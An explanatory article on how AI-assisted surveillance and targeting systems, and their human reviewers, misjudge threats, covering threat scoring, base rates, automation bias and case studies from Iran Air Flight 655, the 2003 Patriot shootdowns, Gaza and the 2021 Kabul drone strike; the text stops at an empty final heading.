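# Errors in judging what is a threat: AI-assisted surveillance and drone targeting

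## How a system judges what is a threat, and the ways it can be wrong

AI-assisted surveillance and targeting uses software to search video, radar tracks, phone records and similar data for people, vehicles, aircraft or buildings that may be a threat. Armed forces use it to find targets, border agencies to pick out smugglers, and some schools to watch camera feeds for guns. Most of these tools are decision-support systems, in which the software gathers data and flags, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides what to do.

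Military decision support systems predate the current interest in AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe decades of rule-based tools, for instance in air defence, where the same input always gives the same output. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output. The three researchers use the word "support" only because it is the common term. In their view, it implies that the software helps, when it can also weaken the human role. Use of these systems is spreading nonetheless. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give Ukrainian, Israeli and American examples, including the Maven Smart System, which reportedly gave US commanders in the war against Iran information in minutes that used to take hours or days to get.

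Software can correctly identify a truck in camera footage without establishing whether the truck is a threat. Threat relevance here means whether a detected person, object or place matters as a threat to the task at hand. A system can misjudge it through a false alarm (flagging something harmless), a miss (leaving a real threat unflagged), or by putting either in the wrong place on a list. "Threat-relevance misjudgement" is a convenient label for these errors, not an established technical term.

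### One truck, five steps

Suppose a drone films a pickup truck on a country road at dusk. Software and people have to get from the picture to a decision in roughly these steps.

The software first has to detect an object by separating a moving patch of pixels from the road, the trees and their shadows. It can miss a truck under a tree, so that no box appears around it on the screen, or it can draw a box around a shadow.

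An image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures, then assigns the patch to a class such as "car", "pickup" or "pickup with mounted gun". A length of drainpipe on the roof rack may be enough to make it label an ordinary pickup as armed. Still, detection and classification are the easier part to test, since anyone with a good enough picture can check the label against it.

A person or program needs information beyond the picture to judge the third matter, relevance. For example, the truck may have stopped twice at a house on a list of suspected weapons stores. The judgment can still be wrong even when the box and the label are both right, because the house may have changed hands a year ago or the driver may have been delivering bread.

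Next, the system ranks the truck against other possible threats. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) describes threat evaluation in air defence as judging whether something intends harm, then ordering threats from most to least serious so that defenders know what to deal with first. But the ranking is only relative. If every vehicle on the road that evening is harmless, one of them will still be at the top of the list, and an analyst who has time to check only ten entries will miss a real threat ranked eleventh.

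Finally, a person looks at a clip, a label and a score, and approves the flag, rejects it or asks for more information. He can approve a wrong flag or reject a right one. Doroftei et al. note that operators of counter-drone systems must tell drones from birds, reconcile contradictory sensor readings and assess the pilot's intent, often within seconds. An analyst with so little time cannot recheck the earlier steps. His map shows a dot labelled "weapons store" but doesn't show that the label came from the out-of-date list.

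### How a threat score is built

After a system judges which items are relevant, it usually gives each one a numerical score and ranks them by it. Real attacks are too rare to supply much data for setting these scores, so designers often start from the opinions of experienced people.

The US Navy used officers' judgements to develop threat ratings for aircraft approaching its ships. *Air Threat Assessment*, a 2002 paper by Liebhaber and Feher, summarises studies of officers who had worked in the control rooms of ships with the Aegis air-defence system. Together the officers drew on 18 cues, and each officer typically used between 6 and 13. The six cues that carried the most weight were the country the aircraft probably came from, its reply to an electronic identification signal, intelligence reports, altitude, nearness to a commercial air route, and its radar emissions. An officer first judged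 what kind of aircraft it was, which gave a baseline rating, and then raised or lowered the rating with each cue. The resulting algorithm rated threats on a scale from 1 to 7. Near a coast, it added 0.2 to the rating for a speed of 250 knots and 1.8 for 500 knots. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants. Thales, the French defence company, has also worked on deriving a drone's threat level from experts' past judgements.

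That 0.71 measures agreement with experts, not with the facts, and the same studies give reasons to distinguish the two. When data contradicted the officers' first idea of what an aircraft was, they kept the idea and fitted the contradiction into it, offering an explanation in about 36% of such cases. A single heavily weighted cue could change their rating regardless of the overall pattern. Software that closely reproduces expert ratings will also reproduce habits like these. Some officers told the researchers that they had less confidence in numerical threat ratings, because a number implies a precision that a subjective judgement does not have, and that they preferred "high", "medium" and "low".

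Weights can also come from comparisons. In *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026), a decision-maker compares six criteria two at a time (range, speed, altitude, lethality, intent and angle of attack), and the method turns the resulting 15 judgements into a ranking of aircraft. A sensor cannot measure intent directly, as it can altitude, but according to the 2009 paper, heading, velocity, altitude and speed help to predict it. A designer who combined the two methods would count speed twice, once as its own criterion and once as part of intent.

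Systems that combine several indicators can overstate a threat by counting the same fact twice. *Automatic threat evaluation for border security and surveillance*, by van den Broek, van der Velde and colleagues, describes a score for low-flying aircraft and drones near the Strait of Gibraltar, where smugglers use both. For each indicator, such as distance from a forbidden area, an expert draws a curve that divides a total of 1 between "suspect", "non-suspect" and "unknown". If two indicators each put 0.6 on "suspect" and 0.4 on "unknown" (the figures are made up), the rule for combining them leaves "unknown" only where both are uninformative, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so "suspect" rises to 0.84. That is reasonable if the indicators are independent. But if they are high speed and high altitude, and fast aircraft tend to fly high anyway, much of the rise comes from counting the same evidence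 twice. The designers' remedy is to merge strongly correlated attributes into one indicator, which works only for correlations that somebody has noticed.

The designers' second and deeper difficulty was that signs of innocence are harder to list than signs of guilt, because smugglers also behave normally most of the time. For example, being far from a forbidden area proves nothing, although being close to one is suspicious. Apart from a registered flight plan, they found hardly any useful indicator of innocence, and a system with only suspicious indicators would probably give high scores to everything it assessed. So they added a constant vote for "normal". With a vote of 0.5, the 0.84 in the example falls to 0.42, "non-suspect" gets 0.08, and the remaining 0.5 goes to "unknown" because the evidence now conflicts. This is a sensible repair, and it keeps "we know nothing" separate from "we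 know it is harmless". But the size of the constant is a human guess about how common innocence is, and the score depends heavily on it. The designers say the operational benefit has yet to be proven in practice.

Threat scores can also be wrong because of simple errors in how they are calculated. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) describes a framework that combines the results of several drone detectors. When three of the detectors were run on background noise, each correctly reported no drone and gave its confidence in that result. The formula for combining the results treated these values as confidence that a drone was present, and produced a threat score of 0.68. The developers found and fixed the fault, but an operator who saw only the score could not have done so.

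A system usually infers the intent of people on the ground from their speed, route and associations, but these don't show why people act as they do. A car may go fast because the driver is attacking, fleeing, or taking someone to hospital. Two men may use the same road every day because both belong to a militia or because there is no other road. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian harm monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows an invented man who scores seven out of ten on a system that classes everyone at seven or above as a member of the enemy force. The evidence against him includes six phone calls to enemy personnel in two weeks, a share of his online contacts, and three trips near a base. All of this could be true of a fighter, a fighter's brother, or a man who sells vegetables to the barracks. The story is fiction by critics of such systems, so it isn't evidence of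 how often this happens, but it does show that more calls and trips, however accurately logged, would raise the score without distinguishing the fighter from the vegetable seller.

### Thresholds

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the value above which the software flags an item or a person acts on it. Threats that score above the threshold are hits, and those below it are misses. Harmless items above the threshold are false alarms, and those below it are correct rejections. The hit rate is the share of threats that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that do.

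Psychologists who study how people search for rare objects distinguish two things that affect accuracy, sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "target" (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). The same distinction applies to software. Threats tend to score higher than harmless items, but the two ranges of scores overlap, so any threshold within the overlap misclassifies some items. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless items, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing the overlap itself requires better evidence.

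The threshold for flagging someone should therefore depend on the consequences of a wrong decision. Van den Broek and colleagues base it on how much damage a real threat would do and how many patrols are free to respond. They leave out the harm to anyone wrongly flagged, which may be an hour's delay at a border, but the omission would be much harder to defend if the response were a missile strike.

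### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of flagged items that are real threats is the precision, and it depends on something outside the system altogether: the base rate, or the share of real threats among everything the system examines. Call the base rate p, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f. Out of all items, a fraction hp are threats that the system flags, and a fraction f(1 − p) are harmless items that it flags as well. So

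precision = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

In a hypothetical example, a system checks 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are threats. It has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so it flags 95 of the threats and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless vehicles. Only 95 of its 2,093 flags are correct, which is a precision of about 4.5%, or roughly one in 22.

This system scores 98% on the most common measure, accuracy, which is the share of all vehicles it puts in the right group. A system that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. An accuracy figure, including those the press has reported for the Pentagon's Project Maven, therefore doesn't show how many flags are right unless the base rate is also given. Near a front line where one vehicle in ten is hostile, the same software with the same error rates would reach a precision of 84%. If someone tested it there and then moved it to a city, most of its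 flags would be wrong, even with the same code. For half of its flags to be right at the original base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

Moving the threshold helps, at a price. If the scores of threats and of harmless vehicles both follow bell curves of equal width, the trade looks like this:

| Threshold | Threats flagged | Threats missed | Harmless vehicles flagged | Precision |
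|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99 | 1 | about 8,500 | about 1% |
| As above | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | about 4.5% |
| Higher | 79 | 21 | about 200 | about 28% |

The system can still be useful with a precision of 4.5%. One vehicle in a thousand is a threat, but among flagged vehicles it is one in 22, so the list may be very good for helping an analyst with a second source of information decide where to look next. It would be a terrible list of targets, because about 21 in 22 of the vehicles on it are not threats.

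### The person who checks

The usual response to these errors is to have a person review every flag, but how much this helps depends on how many false flags the reviewer rejects. Suppose the reviewer passes all 95 true flags and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 200 harmless vehicles get through, and precision rises to about 32%. If the reviewer mostly defers to the software and rejects only half of the false flags, 999 harmless vehicles get through and precision is about 9%. In both cases, the software is the same and a human has approved every target.

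Even the example of the careful reviewer is optimistic, because it assumes someone who passes every true flag, and nobody does. When targets are rare, people tend to demand more evidence before they say yes, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%. A reviewer who missed 30% of the true flags would pass 66 or 67 of the 95, and the share of passed flags that are true would drop from 32% to 25%. A targeting analyst might not err in this direction, though. The effect is strongest when people learn after each answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe classification tasks without such feedback in which people stretched the category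 as real examples became scarce. Analysts who seldom find out whether they were right may behave more like the people in those tasks.

How many false flags a reviewer can reject depends mostly on what evidence he has. If he checks a flag against the same old list of weapons stores that produced it, he will agree with it however conscientious he is. An independent review uses evidence other than what produced the flag, such as a fresh look at who uses the house, a source on the ground, or film from another day. In the Airwars story, the analyst has three minutes to go through evidence that the system itself has gathered, translated and classified, and he skips part of it. That procedure could not have revealed a mistranslated message.

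Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a talk about nuclear regulation, argues that review gradually changes when people routinely see the machine's output before forming their own view, and that the change is hard to notice from within. So a reviewer with separate evidence may still lean towards the score if they see it first.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice from the machine, as when the reviewer in the example approves one of the 1,998 false flags. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Five real threats are among the 97,907 vehicles that the system did not flag, and a reviewer who sees only flags cannot find them. Stein warns that people treat the lack of an alert as evidence, even when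 it reflects only the limits of what the system can detect.

Researchers have measured this effect more often in medicine than in the military. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These results make it plausible that a human reviewer would let half of a system's false flags through.

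The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have seen the algorithm do better overall. A reviewer in the example is right to doubt each flag, since 21 in 22 are wrong. He shows algorithm aversion if he stops reading the list and goes back to picking vehicles by eye, which gives him a worse chance of finding the hundred.

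A person can avoid one fault without falling into the other, as Kahn and colleagues point out, and someone with well-judged trust in the machine would show neither. Better software alone does not produce well-judged trust. They cite a finding that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, presumably because the more accurate system gives them less practice in doubting it. In the example, halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would cut the false flags to 999. But if the improvement also made the reviewer less careful, so that he rejected only half of the false flags instead of nine in ten, he would accept about 500 harmless vehicles as threats, compared with 200 before the upgrade.

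## Two air-defence errors: Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. In all three cases, a computer system tracked an aircraft that posed no threat, people mistook it for an attacker, and someone gave the order to fire.

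Writers often present the two cases as opposites. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported in 1988 that the crew of the Vincennes had been blamed for misreading correct radar data. After an official review of the Patriot, SpaceNews reported that the system had too much autonomy and its operators too small a role in choosing targets. On this reading, the Vincennes crew showed algorithm aversion by rejecting correct data from a machine, while the Patriot operators showed automation bias by trusting a system that was wrong. The inquiries partly support this reading, more so for the Patriot than for the Vincennes.

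### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US commanders had warned their ships to expect trouble over the 4 July weekend. The airliner left 27 minutes late, so when it appeared on radar, the operator who checked the timetable would have found no departure due then.

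The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with tapes from the ship's Aegis air-defence system. Part of the evidence concerns transponders, which answer an electronic challenge with a code. Any aircraft can answer in what the Navy calls Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II.

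| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, Mode III only | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | about 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that an F-14 is approaching; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
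| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, climbing | Soon afterwards, the captain begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing | Two missiles leave the ship |

The F-14 label came from a separate display. When the identification supervisor selected the departing aircraft, his equipment began to query transponders in the area around it. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the query area had to be moved by hand, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals were carrying unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered with Mode II code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis never attached that code to Flight 655.

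A colleague, the tactical information coordinator, challenged the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14. He was also the main source of the reports that it was diving, although his own console would have shown it climbing. By the end he was shouting, and he told investigators that he had spoken up at every opportunity because he feared the senior officers, busy with the speedboats, would forget the aircraft.

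Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists how someone could report the opposite of what was on his screen. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The officers in Liebhaber and Feher's studies did something milder when they explained away data that contradicted their first assessment of an aircraft. Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator may simply have read out the distance, which was falling, and others mistook it for the altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers himself.

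The crew's memories afterwards were no more accurate. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft was briefly at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreck fell into the sea. The ship's report that day gave the same figure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the Pentagon's first public account described the airliner as diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

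The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation, in which the report of a descent was true but described a different aircraft. The Vincennes first tracked Flight 655 as number 4474. Aegis then matched this track to one from the frigate Sides and used that ship's number, 4131. The computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Captain Will Rogers asked about 4474, someone correctly told him it was descending at 450 knots.

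Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft shared the number 4131 at the time, but this version requires only that the captain asked for an out-of-date number. Fogarty's timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52 and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Flight 655 was then flying at about 360 knots. If the Navy's historians are right, the system gave the captain accurate data that misled him because it had reassigned the number to another aircraft.

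### Whether the false reports mattered

The two senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed about the effect of the altitude error. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report had been decisive. He added that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

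Crowe meant this to defend the captain, but it also describes a test that an airliner could hardly pass. Flight 655 was inside a 20-mile-wide air route, but an attacker might hide in one. It sent a civil code, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes did the same. The ship detected no fighter radar, but an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Each point is fair, but together they meant that nearly every sign that the aircraft was harmless counted for little. The designers of the Gibraltar border system also had difficulty finding signs of innocence.

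Meanwhile, the crew saw evidence of an attack in behaviour that an airliner might also show. The aircraft flew towards the ship because its route to Dubai passed close by. It did not answer radio warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. Even if the pilot had heard the warnings, he might not have known they were for him, because they gave a course, a speed and sometimes a position, but not the transponder code he had set himself. Fogarty proposed adding the code to future warnings, but Crist rejected this because he considered the existing revised wording adequate.

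Recent experience also made an attack seem more likely. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week, so the aircraft that crews chose to challenge were a poor guide to how common threats were among all the aircraft on their radar.

### The Tornado

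Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles to intercept them. Its role in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews had no general mission to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

On the night of 22 March, Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Patriot computer identified enemy missiles by flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a friendly transponder reply. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

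The crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly at them. The system queried the object's transponder and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired under rules that allowed self-defence.

The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it had lost power, and the airmen had no warning in the cockpit. A reply in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented the classification and the shot. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would have made no difference if the whole transponder had lost power.

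The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working transponder.

Training made the error more likely. The Ministry of Defence summary describes crews who were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to the particular dangers in Iraq or to spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited a short time, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

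*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, the training and the planning of air routes. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

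### The F/A-18

Eleven days later, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. One Patriot battery identified a jet as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, where staff marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also identified a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. Operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

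The summary did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a faster missile. The Post does not say how long they had, so the one-minute estimate for the Tornado may not apply. But the account does show how one error came to look like several confirmations.

Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 flights. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same flight once in 100 million. But suppose the second battery repeats the first one's error half the time, because it uses similar equipment to watch the same flight path. Both will then be wrong once in 20,000 flights, so requiring them to agree only halves the number of false alarms. An independent review could have used what the Navy knew about where its own jets were.

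The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Mode 4 identification system performed very poorly during the war. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem, since many training exercises had already revealed it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar did not share data nearly as well as people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be left with little information beyond its own.

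The panel also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic way of operating. It suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries shot down two of those aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. Because the base rate of threats was low, even this small error rate meant that two of the 11 targets engaged, or 18%, were friendly.

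### How well the usual account fits

Fogarty gives the best support for the usual view of the Vincennes. He concluded that if the captain had relied only on Aegis data, he might not have fired. The captain's air-warfare adviser could have seen on his console that the aircraft was climbing, but he accepted what he heard. The adviser told the inquiry that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

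This is still a poor example of algorithm aversion, because neither man compared the computer's altitude with the one a colleague reported and preferred the colleague's. The captain normally left the consoles to operators better trained to read them, so he had reason to think he was hearing what the system showed. The supervisor who started the F-14 report had believed his equipment, although its reading probably came from another aircraft.

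The displays made such mistakes easy. The large screens the captain and his advisers watched could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on a smaller readout, which they had to check more than once to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way for the transponder challenge to follow the selected aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

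The crew also did not reject a correct verdict from Aegis, because Aegis gave none. It recorded the altitude and the code correctly, but as Crowe pointed out, nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft, so people had to judge from the data whether an aircraft was a threat.

The captain of the Sides used a less capable radar but correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he saw a gradual climb and no sign of an F-14's electronics. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew a better picture than his own. His excessive trust in Aegis therefore contributed to a shootdown that people usually cite as an example of too little trust in the machine.

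The usual account fits the Tornado better, since the British board and the Defense Science Board both criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. But a more sceptical Patriot crew would still have had poor communications and no transponder reply from the aircraft. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, but if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, it might have killed them. In its introduction to a report by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with long experience of the Patriot, the Center for a New American Security describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

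The same kind of error happened again in December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. The cruiser's crew had mistaken a jet for an anti-ship missile. Friendly markings then appeared on the display and a voice on the radio told them to stop shooting, but Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment.

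A rule to check the particular claim on which the decision to fire depended would have been more useful to both crews than advice to trust the system more or less. On the Vincennes, the adviser could have glanced at his own console to see whether the aircraft was descending. The Patriot crew needed someone outside the battery who could tell them that a Tornado was coming home, and a reliable way to reach that person within a minute. Advice to trust the system less might have saved the Tornado if it had led the crew to wait, but it would not have helped Flight 655, because the taped Aegis data was among the best evidence that the aircraft was climbing normally. Advice to go by what the system showed might have stopped the Vincennes from firing, but the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado by doing so.

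## Drone video misread by people: Gaza and Kabul

In Gaza in 2009 and 2014, and in Kabul in 2021, people watching drone video mistook civilians for fighters, even though drone crews can watch the people they may attack, sometimes for hours. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries judged aircraft from symbols and numbers. According to the published findings, the errors in Gaza and Kabul came from people misreading the pictures, not from image-recognition software like Project Maven's. The legal scholar Krebs compares the military investigations of all three strikes in *Above the law* (2023), the source of most of the detail on Gaza here.

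### Firewood

On 4 January 2009, during an Israeli offensive in Gaza, soldiers ordered members of the al-Samouni family to leave their homes and gather in a relative's house. About 100 people, mostly women and children, were there by noon. Early the next morning, five men went outside to collect firewood for baking bread. A grainy drone image showed them holding long, cylindrical objects, which people in an Israeli war room took for rocket-propelled grenades. The first projectile killed two of the men. Within five minutes, two or three more had hit the house, bringing the death toll to 21.

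Palestinian fighters had used such grenades in the preceding days, and Krebs suggests that the grenades came easily to mind. This is her inference, because the military investigators accepted the misreading as an explanation and did not ask about its cause.

The army itself had sent the family to that house, which was better evidence against a threat than anything in the image. Its communications with the battalion on the ground included information about the order, but the investigation does not show whether anyone in the war room considered it. A sharper image might have distinguished wood from a weapon, but someone who knew that 100 civilians were sheltering in the house should have interpreted even the blurred one differently.

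In 2012 military prosecutors decided against legal action, finding that nobody had killed the family knowingly or through criminal negligence. Richard Goldstone, the judge who led a United Nations inquiry, had first called the attack a deliberate strike on civilians, but he withdrew that finding after learning of the drone image. Krebs (2021), in *Predictive Technologies in Preventive Counterterrorism*, objects that blaming the technology in this way leaves nobody accountable for a judgement that a person made.

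### Children on a beach

On 16 July 2014, Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas operatives would gather at a compound in Gaza harbour. The day before, the forces had struck a container there that they suspected held ammunition. At about 4 pm, drone operators saw several figures run into the compound towards the container and identified them as Hamas operatives. A missile killed one of them, a child. The others fled, and a second missile killed three more children on the public beach. The four were aged 10 and 11.

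Four other children were injured, although the operators had counted only three or four figures in all. Krebs suggests that the operators had zoomed in so closely that the other children were outside the frame.

The forces believed the compound was fenced and could be entered only through a guarded gate, so they assumed that anyone inside belonged to Hamas. As far as Krebs could establish, nobody used the drone to check the fence or the gate. If children could walk in from the beach, a person's presence there was weak evidence that they belonged to Hamas.

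A naval intelligence officer testified that children and men run differently and that he "had a feeling we hit adults". The only visible sign anyone cited was that the figures moved swiftly, but children on a beach do that too. They were also scattered, whereas trained fighters might have kept some order. Journalists at a nearby hotel had photographed them, and Israel's Attorney General accepted that an observer on the ground could easily see they were children. The state argued that the operators could not have known this from the air. A military expert who reviewed the video agreed that it was very difficult to tell.

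This defence may clear the operators of overlooking something obvious, but it undermines the case for the strike. The forces had relied on the video to establish that no civilians were present, which it could not do if operators were unable to tell a ten-year-old from a man in it.

After the first missile, the operators asked over the radio where the compound ended because they were worried about hitting civilians on the beach. Krebs found no sign that anyone answered before the second missile. Israel's military legal authorities closed the case in 2015, finding no breach of Israeli or international law. The Attorney General rejected an appeal in 2019, and the High Court dismissed a petition in 2022 after seeing confidential intelligence in a hearing without the petitioners.

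### Eight hours over Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State, attacked Kabul airport. The attack killed 13 US service members and, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, a US drone crew followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city and destroyed it with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

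General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, gave the timeline at a press briefing, published as CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, US forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them contradictory. One recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Corolla. The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. As many as six drones were watching a compound that US forces linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla drove up.

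Later accounts explain how analysts interpreted what followed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the findings of the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said. A former US official writing in Just Security compares the military's account with what journalists learned about Ahmadi's day.

| Local time | What the drones showed | How analysts read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
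| 08:52 | A white Corolla stops at the watched compound and its occupants collect a bag | The expected car, and a computer bag like the one used in the airport attack | Ahmadi's boss gives him a laptop bag |
| 09:35–11:22 | The car stops at a second compound, where three men unload bags and jugs | A possible match for a new report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | Ahmadi is at his employer's office |
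| Through the day | The car makes several stops, and men get in and out | "Evasive" driving on an "erratic" route, as if to avoid security cameras | An aid worker is driving around the city |
| 14:00–15:47 | Men load the boot with care | Explosives, judging by the size, apparent weight and handling | Ahmadi is taking water home, where the supply is unreliable |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard, a gate closes and a man approaches | A staging post and a fellow conspirator | Ahmadi is home, and the man is his cousin |

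The missile struck at 16:53. It produced a much larger fireball than the team expected, which they took as proof that the car had been full of explosives. Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause.

Said attributed the misreadings partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for an existing belief and to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for it. An observation supports a suspicion only to the extent that a guilty person is more likely than an innocent one to produce it. Suppose the chance that the car carried a bomb was initially 1 in 100, and analysts then made five independent observations. If each was twice as likely with a bomber driving as with an ordinary driver, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 32:99, a probability of about 24%. If analysts who already suspected the driver treated each observation as five times as likely with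 a bomber driving, they would reach 97% from the same video. If ordinary drivers did all these things just as often as bombers, the probability would stay at 1%.

The figures are invented, but carrying bags, giving people lifts and closing a gate are probably close to this last case. The readings also weren't independent, because analysts made each one assuming that this was the right car. For example, careful handling suggests explosives if the man is a suspected bomber, but otherwise it suggests full water containers.

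That assumption came from linking the intelligence to one house. McKenzie defended the link in CENTCOM's September briefing by saying that militants fired rockets at the airport from the compound the next day, though he later said they fired from "near" it. In November, Said concluded that the intelligence was probably sound but that analysts had wrongly linked it to that house and car. According to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), he also said US forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for.

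### What could have stopped the Kabul strike

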